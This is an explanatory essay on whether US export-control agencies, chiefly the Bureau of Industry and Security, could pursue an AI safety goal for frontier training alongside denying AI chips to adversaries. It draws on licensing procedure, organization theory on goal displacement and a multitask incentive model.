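# Can export-control agencies take on AI safety goals? Mission and goal displacement in the control of AI chips

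## Export-control agencies, AI chips and the two goals

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get a government license before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls on items with both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 these items have included the most advanced AI chips, which companies use to train AI models (training is the long computation in which a model learns from data). Frontier training, meaning training at or near the highest level of capability so far reached, requires a great many of these chips. The legal power to decide who gets them is therefore a compute lever, meaning a say in who can build the most capable models.

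So far BIS has used chip controls mainly for a denial goal, which is to keep the technology from adversary states, their militaries and their companies. Alan Estevez, who headed the bureau under President Biden, told The Wire China that the controls were meant to slow the development of AI for military use in China. BIS's announcement of the October 2023 update, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), also cites China's military modernization.

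Suppose instead that a company in California or France is about to train a model more capable than any before it, with little testing and weak protection against misuse. No adversary is involved. Holding that company back would serve the safety goal of preventing harm from careless AI development, whoever the developer is. BIS is a natural candidate for the job because it already controls exports of AI chips. Its ability to do the job depends partly on the law, but we also need to know how such agencies work to judge whether it would keep doing the job once older aims competed for the same officials' attention. We can start with the path of an ordinary license application.

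### One license application

An American supplier that wants to ship several thousand advanced chips to a data center in Malaysia owned by a Malaysian company must first classify the chips itself, by matching them with a numbered entry on the government's list of controlled items. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090 and the servers that contain them under 4A090. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains the current rules in terms of these two entries. A seller in doubt can ask BIS, which has 14 days to answer under its *Part 750*, the part of the Export Administration Regulations on license applications.

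Whether the shipment needs a license depends on the destination, the recipient and the use. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), shipments to about 40 countries already needed one, as did shipments to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, wherever those companies operated. In November 2026 a new rule extended the requirement to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule exempts recipients with an American parent company as long as the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. The Malaysian buyer has no American parent, so the supplier must apply for a license.

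The application describes the item, the intended use and all the parties. BIS analyzes these together with any intelligence on the parties' reliability. What the applicant must show depends on the review policy for the destination, under which officials may start from a presumption of denial or judge case by case. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from presumed denial to case-by-case review, and its conditions in the Federal Register give a fair idea of what such a review covers. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume that the seller ships for use in the United States. The order may not take manufacturing capacity away from American users. The buyer must screen its own customers so that no unauthorized party can use the chips remotely. The first two conditions protect American buyers,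 the third guards against diversion, and none concerns how carefully the buyer trains its models.

A 90-day clock starts when BIS registers the application. Within nine days, BIS must check the classification and then approve the application, return it, refer it to other departments, or announce that it intends to deny it. Defense, State and Energy may review any application, though each can waive review of the types it does not need to see. Defense deals mainly with controls for national security and regional stability, and Energy with nuclear proliferation. State covers the widest range, from missile technology to terrorism and sanctions.

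From 2015 to June 2021, Mi-Yong Kim chaired the first of the committees that settle disputes. She describes each department's role in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*. Defense considers whether the export would strengthen the recipient's military, and State considers how it would affect relations with the recipient's country. Commerce runs the system and raises economic points, for instance that a denial achieves nothing if a foreign competitor will sell the same item the next day. Kim insists that Commerce does not argue for industry at the expense of security. She is describing her own department, though, and she wrote the piece to oppose an amendment in Congress that she thought would let a single agency dominate the process.

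The reviewing departments have 30 days to recommend approval, with or without conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must cite a basis in both the statute and the regulations, and a department that sends no properly reasoned recommendation is treated as having no objection. Objections based on AI safety would need such a basis too. A Defense official who thought that the Malaysian data center's customers trained models recklessly would have to present this recklessness as a threat to national security or foreign policy under some existing provision.

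If the departments disagree, the case climbs a ladder.

| Body | Who decides | How | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating Committee | The chair, a Commerce civil servant | Alone in most cases, after hearing Commerce, Defense, State and Energy | 14 days after the deadline for recommendations |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | The same four departments, with a political appointee from Commerce in the chair | Majority vote; in a tie the Operating Committee chair's decision stands | 11 days after the appeal |
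| Export Administration Review Board | Senior officials, with the Secretary of Commerce in the chair | Majority vote | 11 days after the appeal |

A department has five days to appeal any decision it loses, and the department's head can appeal the board's decisions to the president. Kim estimated that about 1% of applications reached the Operating Committee and that 5% to 10% of its decisions went on to the next level, or about one in every 1,000 to 2,000 applications. She also reported that new rules on Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and on other restricted buyers had recently increased the caseload.

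At the end of the review, BIS approves the application, denies it or returns it without action. A license covers only the items, uses and parties in the application, and it may carry conditions. BIS must send the applicant its reasons before a denial takes effect, and the applicant has 20 days to respond. The 90 days do not include certain checks on the buyer or negotiations over assurances from foreign governments, so the supplier in the example could wait much longer than three months.

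The Government Accountability Office, the audit body of Congress, found in *Export Controls* (2025) that, in practice, reviewing officials had sometimes recommended denial only to start the dispute procedure, because that was how they could see all the information on a case. Defense officials also named seven licenses from which BIS had removed conditions after the Operating Committee had agreed to them. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five, and said the conditions either repeated assurances the exporter had already given or did not apply to the transaction.

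Five licenses are very few, and BIS's explanation may be right. Still, the Defense officials learned of the changes only when they searched old cases for precedents. BIS told the auditors that it had agreed in 2023 to stop such removals and to send disputed conditions through the interagency procedure. The auditors doubted that this would solve the problem, because the seven cases had already gone through that procedure. GAO records that Commerce accepted the recommendation to consult the other departments before making such changes, but said in December 2025 that it planned no further response. If another department attached a safety condition to a license, Commerce would largely decide whether it stayed.

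### The Entity List, the letter and the deemed export

While a license decision covers one transaction, the Entity List names foreign companies and other parties that may not receive controlled American items without a license. Officials list a party because they have reason to believe it acts, or may act, against US national security or foreign policy. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* assigns the decision to the End-User Review Committee, made up of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Any member may propose a party, and the committee votes within 30 days unless all members agree to wait. A majority can add a party, but removing one or changing its entry requires a unanimous vote. Members who lose a vote can appeal through the same process as in a license case.

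The voting rules are reversed for validated end-users, foreign buyers that BIS has approved in advance to receive certain items without individual licenses. BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748* requires a unanimous vote to approve one but only a majority vote to remove one, so both sets of rules make it easier to restrict exports than to permit them.

On paper, the other departments can outvote Commerce on a listing, but Commerce chairs the committee and drafts the entry. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that his department, State and Defense had favored listing the Singapore company Megaspeed for months, but that Commerce "has the pen", The Korea Times reported in *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

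Estevez told The Wire China that the list exists to deny access to American technology. He did not expect a listing to reform companies, although some did change and came off it. This makes the list an awkward tool for the safety goal, which is to make a careless developer careful. Once the developer is careful it should get its chips back, but a single department could block its removal from the list.

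BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter to notify it that specified exports now need a license. The requirement binds the company immediately, without a public rulemaking. The End-User Review Committee can use such a letter instead of a published listing, and the November 2026 rule gave BIS a new power of this kind for advanced chips.

A deemed export occurs when someone in the United States releases controlled technology, such as design data, to a foreign person who is also in the country. The law treats the release as an export even though nothing is shipped. A license to release technology to a company normally covers the company's permanent foreign employees, unless BIS adds a condition that excludes some nationalities.

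### What each goal requires

| | Denial goal | Safety goal |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Adversary states, their companies and whoever supplies them | Any careless developer, American and allied firms included |
| What the agency must know | Where the chips are, who owns the buyer, who rents the computing power | What a company is training, how dangerous the model could be, what precautions the company takes |
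| Legal power | Control of exports and of transfers abroad | Control of training itself, at home as well as abroad |
| Success | The adversary gets fewer chips and stays behind | Serious accidents and misuse do not happen, whoever is ahead |
| Who cooperates | Chip sellers, data centers, allied governments | Developers (the targets themselves), outside evaluators, possibly adversary governments |

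Both goals require some of the same groundwork. A Chinese company can rent computing power in a third country without owning a chip, so an agency that wants to deny it that power has to know a data center's customers as well as its hardware. The November 2026 rule takes a large step toward this by requiring a license for chips when the exporter knows they are bound for a foreign data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other restricted countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that the threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

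The exporter must also obtain information on how the data center checks its customers. According to Holland & Knight, if the data center cannot or will not supply this information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. Even a permitted customer can be a problem if it is training models for a restricted company.

An agency with a safety goal would also want these records, since nobody can examine a large training run without first finding it. But the records would be incomplete for that purpose, because the threshold counts only computing power that goes to restricted companies. A French developer could rent ten times as much in the same building without adding to the count.

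The two goals require different work once the agency has found the training run and must judge it. BIS does make some judgments about use. The November rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that shops and social networks use to rank and suggest products or content, provided that the exporter reports the arrangement. But an official can usually tell from a description of what a system does whether it belongs in that category. Whether a developer has tested a new model well enough is a matter of degree, and judging it takes people who can run evaluations and interpret the results. Commerce has some of these people at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which it set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In her Bass, Berry & Sims article, Kim mentions the institute among the agencies that may attend meetings on license disputes but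 not vote.

Restraining an American firm raises a deeper conflict. Estevez regards export controls as a way to gain time. They lose their effect as the adversary catches up, so the United States has to keep advancing its own technology. On this reasoning, an order that slowed an American developer would set back the denial goal. One reply is that a wide lead gives the leader room to be careful, so controls on China make caution at home easier. This holds only if someone is willing to give up part of the lead for caution, and the denial goal gives officials no reason to do that.

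BIS also has a promotion goal, to help American firms sell abroad and stay ahead technologically. GAO says its mission includes "promoting continued U.S. strategic technology leadership". A safety goal would join two older goals that both favor the rapid progress of American companies.

### Where export law stops

Export law covers exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and changes of end user or end use within a foreign country. It does not cover domestic training as such. If one California company sells chips to another, which trains a model on them in Texas, nothing has left the country. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy then have no license application to review, even if the training is careless.

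The exact position of this boundary is in dispute. BIS used to advise that a company that only provides computing capacity is not exporting, because it sends the user no "commodity, software, or technology". Under the November 2026 rule, a foreign data center makes a transfer that needs authorization when it begins to provide restricted companies with computing power above the threshold, even if the chips arrived lawfully years before. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes this as extending controls beyond physical shipment. WilmerHale doubts that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the regulations, supports all of this extension. It points out that BIS had urged Congress to pass a bill on remote access, which has not become law and would have been unnecessary if BIS already had the power.

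One part of the 2018 Act applies even without an export. According to BIS, it covers certain activities of Americans anywhere in the world, such as consulting or transport services. BIS officials told GAO that these provisions concern weapons of mass destruction and foreign military intelligence. The rules on deemed exports apply inside American laboratories, but an employee's nationality triggers them. Neither set of rules would let BIS stop a training run because it was careless, though the June 2026 order against two models of the American developer Anthropic bears on how far such powers extend.

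Many allied developers depend on chips that come from American suppliers or fall under American rules wherever they are made. BIS could in principle make access to those chips conditional on safe practices if it had a legal basis and required a license, but it does not require one for most close allies. BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which set up worldwide licensing, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

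### Displacement, creep and bureaucratic politics

Even with a sound legal basis for a safety goal, the agency could gradually stop pursuing it. Goal displacement occurs when an organization replaces its official goal with another, often that of following a rule or meeting a measure that was meant to serve the official goal. For example, a bus company might rate its drivers on punctuality because passengers want a reliable service. A driver who is running late might then skip a stop where people are waiting, which protects the rating but fails the passengers it was meant to help.

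Mission creep is the gradual extension of an organization's work beyond its original purpose. For example, a public library might start lending tools, then help people with tax forms, and a few years later run a repair workshop. If it still lends books as well as it ever did, its mission has crept but none of its goals has been displaced. The bus driver example shows goal displacement without mission creep, because the company never took on new work.

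If BIS began to review AI developers' safety precautions while still denying chips to China as before, that would be mission creep, and quite possibly a good thing. Goal displacement would occur if staff hired to work on safety began to measure their success by the number of chips withheld from China, or if a careless American developer escaped scrutiny because it was ahead of its Chinese rivals. The denial goal could also be displaced, for example if officials approved chip sales to an adversary for the sake of a trade agreement.

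The bureaucratic politics model explains government decisions as the result of bargaining among officials whose agencies have different interests. When a town rebuilds a street, for example, the traffic department wants lanes, the fire service wants width and the parks department wants trees, and the result may be a street that none of them proposed. In her account of license disputes, Kim argues in part that they do not work this way, because the Operating Committee's chair is supposed to apply the rules to the facts as a judge would. Yet she concedes that where no military use is obvious, agencies define national security according to their own missions and, to some extent, the political climate. The announcement of the November 2026 rule fits the bargaining model rather better than the judicial one. In it, BIS described its own regulation as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury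 and the National Security Council, the president's coordinating staff for security policy.

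## What organization theory says about missions and goals

Suppose Congress gave BIS the power it now lacks over domestic training and ordered it to check, before any frontier training run, that the developer had taken adequate precautions, while continuing its work on China. Since the 1940s, sociologists and political scientists have studied what happens to official goals in large organizations. Their accounts point to different threats to the new safety goal: the officials' own rules, the companies they rely on, the staff's idea of their job, and bargaining among departments and the wishes of the president.

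### When following the rules becomes the goal

The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic account of goal displacement in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*, a 1940 essay reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (Merton, 1957). In a large office, officials who apply the same rules to everyone are predictable, so other people can plan around them. This works only if the officials reliably follow the rules, so the organization teaches them to value discipline and rewards it with secure jobs and promotion by seniority. Merton thought that organizations instill more devotion to discipline than they strictly need, much as an engineer builds a bridge to carry more than the expected load. Over time the officials become attached to the rules themselves rather than to their purpose. When a case comes up that no one imagined when the rules were written, the officials apply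 them anyway and defeat that purpose.

His example is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen wanted American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. The naturalization bureau held that he had interrupted his residence by going to Antarctica, although he went on an American-flagged ship as a valued member of an American expedition. An official who considered the purpose of the residence rule would hardly have counted the voyage against him.

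An agency told to prevent careless training would need rules too, such as a computing-power threshold above which developers must apply and a list of tests they must report. If Merton is right, officials would after some years treat a complete file as proof that a model is safe. A developer with a new and dangerous method could avoid review by staying just below the threshold, while a harmless model above it would go through every step. Denial controls have the same weakness, since a chip just under a performance limit may ship freely however useful it is to a foreign military. Merton's argument therefore gives no reason to expect denial to displace safety, because attention to procedure could displace both goals.

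Merton also borrowed the economist Thorstein Veblen's idea of "trained incapacity", a skill that becomes a blind spot when conditions change. BIS licensing officers know how to find out where an item is going, who will receive it and whether the recipient has hidden ties. If they had to assess a laboratory in San Francisco, they might look hardest at its foreign employees and investors, because that is what they know how to look for. The safety goal would then drift toward denial through habit, without anyone having decided that it should.

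Merton gives illustrations but does not compare offices where rules displaced the goal with offices where they did not, so we cannot tell from his essay how common the problem is. The officials in the GAO report on export controls who recommended denial only to gain access to a full case file did the opposite of what Merton described, because they were bending a rule to serve its purpose.

### Dependence on outside groups

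Philip Selznick, who studied under Merton, looked for the cause of goal displacement outside the organization. His book *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) is about the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that Congress created in 1933 to build dams, sell electricity and develop a poor region of the South. The authority had powerful enemies, including private electricity companies, and needed local allies. It ran its farm program through the state agricultural colleges, whose advisers worked closely with the Farm Bureau, a lobby in which better-off farmers had the most influence. These groups helped to protect the authority's electricity business. But people loyal to the colleges also gained influence inside the authority, and its officials came to side with the colleges against other federal agencies that were trying to help poor farmers and conserve soil. The authority also retreated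 from a policy of buying wide strips of land around its reservoirs for public use.

Selznick called this process cooptation, which he defined as "absorbing new elements into the leadership or policy determining structure" of an organization to avert threats to its stability or existence (quoted in Betz 1964, *Philip Selznick*). He distinguished formal cooptation, in which outsiders receive seats and responsibilities but little power, from informal cooptation, in which they receive real influence but perhaps no seat. If BIS set up an advisory committee of chip makers and ignored it, that would be formal cooptation and would leave the bureau's goals unchanged. A chip maker whose objections officials anticipated before drafting a rule would have much more influence.

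What Selznick's argument predicts for BIS depends on whom the agency relies on. BIS relies on exporters, who classify their own chips, report on the data centers they supply and often know more about their customers than officials do. It also relies on the intelligence agencies for information on suspicious buyers and on Congress for money. The safety goal would make it rely on AI developers too, because few people outside the leading companies can say what a large training run is likely to produce. Selznick's argument is therefore as consistent with a drift toward exporters and developers as with a drift toward denial.

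This flexibility is a weakness if we name the group that mattered only afterward, since some group will always have gained. It is better to name the group in advance and predict its influence. For instance, if officials get most of their evidence on safety from the developers, we would expect the standards they enforce to become more like what the developers already do.

Later research gives the general argument some support. *Desperately Seeking Selznick* analyzed performance data from 500 organizations over five years and found that members of an organization's network can bias its actions toward its more advantaged clients. Researchers agree less about the Tennessee Valley Authority itself. Richard Colignon's *Power Plays* reexamined its early history and explained it by open conflict and domination. The same difference would show at BIS, where we would expect safety officials to have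 adopted the exporters' views if exporters had coopted the bureau, but to have fought the exporters and lost if exporters had simply been stronger.

Betz also mentions the complaint that Selznick wrote about organizations as if they were real beings with a character of their own. We can mostly avoid this problem by writing about particular officials and what they need from whom. Selznick (2000), looking back after fifty years in *On Sustaining Research Agendas*, warned against letting cooptation compromise too many of an organization's positive goals. Some compromise may be acceptable, because an agency with no allies may not survive to pursue any goal.

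### Tasks outside the mission

The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in his book *Bureaucracy* (1989) that each agency develops its own culture around its critical tasks, meaning the problems its staff must solve to do their work. When nearly everyone in an agency shares and approves of this culture, Wilson says the agency has a sense of mission. Its staff need less supervision because they already want to do the work, but they also tend to neglect or resist work that seems to be someone else's.

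A review by a policy consultant who writes as davekasten collects many of the book's examples. The Social Security Administration took pride in sending retirement checks on time, and its employees cheered when it extended their hours to evenings and weekends to serve people better. Then it had to decide who was disabled enough to receive benefits, which meant doubting and refusing applicants. It missed deadlines, morale collapsed, and it quarreled with Congress. The FBI did not want money to investigate drug trafficking, because its agents could not solve that problem the way they could solve a kidnapping. The Department of Agriculture tried to give away the food stamp program, which accounted for two-thirds of its budget.

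These cases are evidence that officials don't always want more power and money, contrary to popular belief. They also suggest that Congress could meet resistance even if it gave BIS a generous safety budget. davekasten lists preparing for threats from superintelligent computer programs among the jobs that existing agencies may not want.

The closest example is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which inspects American workplaces. Its inspectors concentrated on clear violations of safety rules, even those that would cause little harm, and gave less attention to health hazards that were more serious but hard to measure. BIS staff could likewise do the easily checked parts of a safety review, such as verifying the number of chips and the names of the customers, without assessing whether the developer had been careful.

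Wilson explained such choices partly by what managers can observe. He called the everyday work of an agency's staff its outputs, and the resulting changes in the world its outcomes. He sorted agencies into four types, depending on whether managers can observe outputs, outcomes, both or neither. The main tasks in controlling AI chips fit these types fairly well.

| Type | Can managers observe the work? | Can they observe the outcome? | Wilson's example | Nearest task in chip control |
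|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Paying retirement benefits | Telling a seller how to classify a chip |
| Procedural | Yes | No | Workplace inspection | Deciding license applications |
| Craft | No | Yes | Criminal investigation | Catching smugglers |
| Coping | No | No | Teaching in schools | Judging whether a developer is careful enough |

A manager at BIS can see how many license applications an officer decided and how long each one took, but nobody can easily see whether a denial left a foreign army weaker. That makes licensing procedural work, and Wilson thought managers of such work rely heavily on standard procedures. Smuggling investigators, by contrast, work out of their supervisors' sight, but an arrest or a seizure shows whether they succeeded.

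Training oversight is harder to manage than either. A supervisor can count an evaluator's reports but would have to repeat much of the work to know whether the evaluator's judgment was sound. Accident records would not help much, because serious accidents should be rare with or without good oversight. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agency oversees 20 training runs a year and that each has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident under poor oversight and a 0.5% chance under good oversight. The probability of a year without accidents is then 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, under poor oversight and 0.995²⁰, or about 90%, under good oversight. The head of the agency, or Congress, could learn almost nothing from one year without accidents about whether oversight was good.

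Managers can try to escape this difficulty by replacing judgment with fixed tests and standard forms. That makes the work visible again, but it also brings back Merton's problem, in which staff come to treat following the rules as the goal.

Orders from the top may not change much. Kettl (2012), in *Bureaucratic Breakdown*, recalls that Wilson divided an agency into operators who do the work, managers above them, and executives who deal with the outside world. Each level has its own culture, and breakdowns between these cultures can end in disaster. The head of BIS could sincerely promise Congress to pursue safety while licensing officers carried on as before.

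Wilson claimed less for his ideas than his readers sometimes do. In a review of his book, davekasten notes that Wilson had "grave doubts" that a real theory of organizations would ever exist. davekasten also points out that several of the agencies Wilson praised, including the FBI, had much worse reputations ten years later. The book is good evidence that agencies sometimes resist a new task, but it doesn't establish how often.

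### Organizational essence

In *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974), Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon and National Security Council staff member, used the term "organizational essence" for the dominant group's view of what an organization's missions and capabilities should be. Pilots dominated the US Air Force in the 1950s, and they saw its essence as flying bombers. Air Force leaders defended the bombers fiercely, but they took less interest in carrying the Army's troops and were slow to embrace long-range missiles, which needed no pilots.

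Halperin's idea resembles Wilson's, but he is more specific about who has to be persuaded and what might persuade them. Career officials accept a role outside their agency's essence if refusing it would damage their standing with their superiors, or if it brings money and authority they can use for the work they prefer. Otherwise they ignore the role, or try to get rid of it if it grows large enough to threaten their position.

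This suggests that BIS would welcome some parts of a safety mandate and resist others. New powers to find large clusters of chips and identify their users would help officials with their work on China. They would have less reason to welcome a duty to stop an American company's training run, or a new staff of model evaluators who competed with export-control specialists for senior posts. The bureau might then ask for every reporting power in the mandate but rarely use them to make a developer more careful.

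If we infer the essence of BIS from what it does and then use that essence to explain what it does, the argument is circular, and no behavior could prove us wrong. We would have to establish the essence separately, for example from the backgrounds of the people who get promoted. The answer is not obvious, because some BIS officials may see their central task as denying technology to adversaries, and others as running a fair and prompt licensing system for exporters. The State, Defense and Energy officials who review licenses come from departments with other priorities, and most of those departments' work has nothing to do with exports.

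### Allison's models and their critics

People commonly explain a government's action as if one person had chosen it for a reason. Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, compared this kind of explanation with two alternatives in his article *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969) and his book *Essence of Decision* (1971).

In the organizational-process model, a government's actions are the outputs of large organizations that follow established routines. Leaders can start, stop or combine these routines, but they can seldom create new ones quickly. An organization's recent behavior is therefore the best guide to what it will do next. In Cuba in 1962, Soviet crews laid out their missile sites in the same pattern they used at home and at first did little to camouflage them, which helped American analysts recognize the sites in photographs. The lack of camouflage is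 hard to explain if the Soviet government acted as a single rational planner, because it had hidden the missiles on the way to Cuba.

Most people now use "bureaucratic politics" to mean the governmental-politics model. Allison stressed that the officials who bargain have unequal skill and power, and he used this inequality to explain, in part, why the United States chose a naval blockade over an air strike. Robert Kennedy, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the presidential adviser Theodore Sorensen came to favor a blockade, and as a group they had unusual influence with the president.

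A researcher applying the two models to BIS would need different evidence for each. For the organizational-process model, they would collect forms, manuals, staffing tables and a long series of past decisions, and look for safety cases that officials had handled exactly like ordinary license cases. For the governmental-politics model, they would need to know who attended the meetings, who drafted the text, who objected and what they received for giving way. Much of this is never written down, and the law keeps license applications confidential. The information that does become public often comes from people who lost an argument, as when Treasury Secretary Bessent complained about Commerce's hold on the drafting of Entity List decisions. Such complaints show that officials bargained, but they are a poor guide to how often bargaining decides the outcome, because officials who agree have no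 reason to complain.

Stephen Krasner attacked the whole bureaucratic approach to explaining policy in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972). He pointed out that the president appoints the heads of departments, decides which of them to listen to and can dismiss them. President Kennedy chose the group that advised him on Cuba, and he made the decision himself. Krasner accepted that officials have a good deal of freedom in matters the president ignores, but thought the president's values explain what happens in those he follows. He also objected on political grounds that blaming the bureaucracy for failed policies excuses elected leaders and leaves voters with nobody to punish.

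Chip controls provide evidence both for and against presidential control. Few license applications go beyond the Operating Committee, so no president could be supervising the ordinary cases, but a president can change the rules for all of them at once. The National Security Council's part in the November 2026 rule looks like bargaining, but Krasner could have cited it as evidence of presidential control because the Council's staff works for the president.

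In a more technical criticism, *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992), Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond argued that simple routines can produce complex, unpredictable behavior when many of them combine. Routines can also improve decisions as well as make them more rigid, since organizations exist partly to overcome the limits of individuals. They argued that the governmental-politics model includes so many factors, from personalities to deadlines, that it is hard to deduce from it what should happen in any particular case. They also thought it gave too little weight to hierarchy, since the president's advisers are his subordinates and cannot bargain with him as equals.

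The remedy is to say exactly who decides and by what rule. Removing a company from the Entity List, for example, requires a unanimous vote. Suppose that five departments vote on removing a company that was listed for careless training and has since reformed, and that each has an independent 80% chance of voting in favor. At least three of the five would favor removal about 94% of the time, but all five would do so only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Real departments influence one another, so the figures are only illustrative. Still, the company could easily stay on the list even if no department had a mission hostile to safety, so we should check for the effects of voting rules before we blame an agency's culture.

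### Agencies that changed

Some agencies have taken on work that their staff once considered outside their mission. The US Army Corps of Engineers built dams and dredged rivers, and environmentalists of the 1960s saw it as an enemy. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, required federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of their major projects. Daniel Mazmanian and Jeanne Nienaber found in *Can Organizations Change?* (1979) that the Corps had responded by adopting new goals, adding environmental staff, making its planning more open and altering some projects. Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984) explains why the new specialists had influence. Outside groups could challenge a poor assessment in court, so the engineers needed the specialists to produce assessments that would hold up there.

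In Selznick's terms, the law had made the Corps depend on a new group. BIS would face less of this pressure, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most of its decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review. A group that thought BIS had approved a reckless training run would have little chance of challenging the approval in court.

The Air Force eventually built long-range missiles. In 1954 it gave the work to a separate office in California under General Bernard Schriever, while civilian officials pressed for speed and feared that the Soviet Union would build them first. Agencies can apparently reassign staff faster than they can change which jobs carry status. The FBI moved many agents from ordinary crime to counterterrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but Amy Zegart reported in *Spying Blind* (2007) that its intelligence analysts still had much lower standing than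 its special agents.

The French sociologist Michel Crozier thought that bureaucracies adjust badly to small errors, so that long periods of routine alternate with short crises in which change comes from the top. He would have expected the FBI to wait for a disaster before changing. *Joint Dynamics of Organizational Culture, Design and Performance*, by the economists Besley and Persson, describes a slower path. In their model, a culture spreads when it does better than its rivals within the organization, and two organizations in the same circumstances can settle into different cultures. A safety culture could therefore last at BIS if people who held it advanced there, but die out in an otherwise identical bureau where they did not. Merton thought that officials' pride in their craft made them especially resistant to changes imposed by others, which is a reason to let them help design their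 new work.

The cases of successful change call for some caution, because scholars tend to write about agencies that changed and pass over the many that did not. In most of the successful cases, the agency could also add new work while keeping the old. The Corps went on building, and the Air Force kept its bombers. BIS would find it harder to add a safety goal whenever delaying an American developer seemed to help a Chinese one.

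### Five predictions

If BIS left a careless American developer alone, any of these theorists could explain why afterward. Their explanations become useful when we state in advance what each one rules out. The predictions below assume that BIS is legally required to pursue safety as well as denial. More than one of them could be true.

| Cause | What we should see | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
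| Rules (Merton, and Allison's organizational-process model) | Officials approve a training run when the file is complete, and apply old thresholds to new methods of training | Officials repeatedly stop or change runs because of dangers that their checklist omits, or correct the checklist within months of finding a gap |
| Dependence (Selznick) | Safety standards move toward the existing practice of the companies that supply officials with information and support | BIS imposes a costly safety requirement against those companies' opposition, and keeps it without help from an equally strong group |
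| Mission (Wilson and Halperin) | Denial work keeps the staff, money and best careers, and officials justify safety cases by pointing to an adversary | Safety staff keep their posts and budget when work on China increases, and BIS restrains domestic developers with no adversary involved |
| Bargaining (Allison's governmental-politics model) | Similar cases end differently when different departments take part or hold the pen, although the president's instructions are the same | Results stay the same after the participants and the drafters change |
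| The president (Krasner) | In matters the president follows, policy changes soon after his preferences do, and denial gives way as easily as safety if he prefers sales | Officials continue an important policy for years against his clear and repeated instructions |

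## What incentive models predict for an agency with two goals

In the theories covered so far, officials neglect a goal out of habit, loyalty or pressure from others. Economists have shown that officials can neglect a goal without any of these. An official may care about safety, and the reward for safety work may stay the same, but the official may still do less of it once another task becomes more rewarding. Whether this happens depends largely on whether doing one task makes the other harder or easier.

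### Rewarding one task out of two

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), takes one of its main examples from a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the tests and spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

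In their model, an employer wants several kinds of work from an employee but cannot see effort, only results that depend partly on luck. The employer ties rewards to these results, and the employee weighs the rewards against the effort required. Even with a single task, the employer should keep the reward weak if the measure is unreliable, because people dislike pay that depends on luck and want compensation for it. When two tasks compete for the employee's time, the employer has another reason to be cautious, because a strong reward for the task it can measure draws effort away from the task it cannot.

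For BIS, the employer could be Congress or the head of the bureau. The rewards could be money, promotion, praise or a friendly hearing in Congress. *Discretionary Authority and Prioritizing in Government Agencies* (Schinkel, Tóth and Tuinstra, 2014) models an agency head who uses part of the budget to influence which cases the staff take up.

### A worked example

Suppose that an official puts an amount of effort d into denial and s into safety, at a total cost of

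½(d² + s²) + g·d·s.

The squared terms mean that each extra unit of a task costs more than the one before. The number g, which lies between −1 and 1, describes how the tasks interact. If g is positive, work on one makes the other more costly, and if g is negative, work on one makes the other cheaper. The official receives a reward of D for each unit of denial work and S for each unit of safety work, and therefore chooses d and s to make

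D·d + S·s − ½(d² + s²) − g·d·s

as large as possible. At the best choice, one more unit of either task would add exactly as much cost as reward:

D = d + g·s and S = s + g·d.

The second equation gives s = S − g·d. Putting this into the first gives D = d + g·S − g²·d, and the same steps work for s, so

d = (D − gS)/(1 − g²) and s = (S − gD)/(1 − g²).

The numbers in the table are illustrative and do not describe BIS. The reward for safety is 6 throughout.

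| Reward for denial (D) | Denial effort, g = 0.5 | Safety effort, g = 0.5 | Safety effort, g = 0 | Safety effort, g = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.67 | 2.67 | 6 | 13.33 |
| 10 | 9.33 | 1.33 | 6 | 14.67 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 6 | 16 |

With g = 0.5 and D = 10, for example, s is (6 − 5)/0.75, or 1.33. When D rises to 12, the official does 12 units of denial work, which raises the burden of the first unit of safety work to 0.5 × 12 = 6. The reward for that unit is also 6, so the official stops doing safety work even though its reward has not fallen. If D rises further, s stays at zero.

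With g = −0.5 and D = 10, s is (6 + 5)/0.75, or 14.67. A larger reward for denial now increases safety work. The efforts in this column are large partly because a negative g makes all the work easier, so the direction of change matters more than the size.

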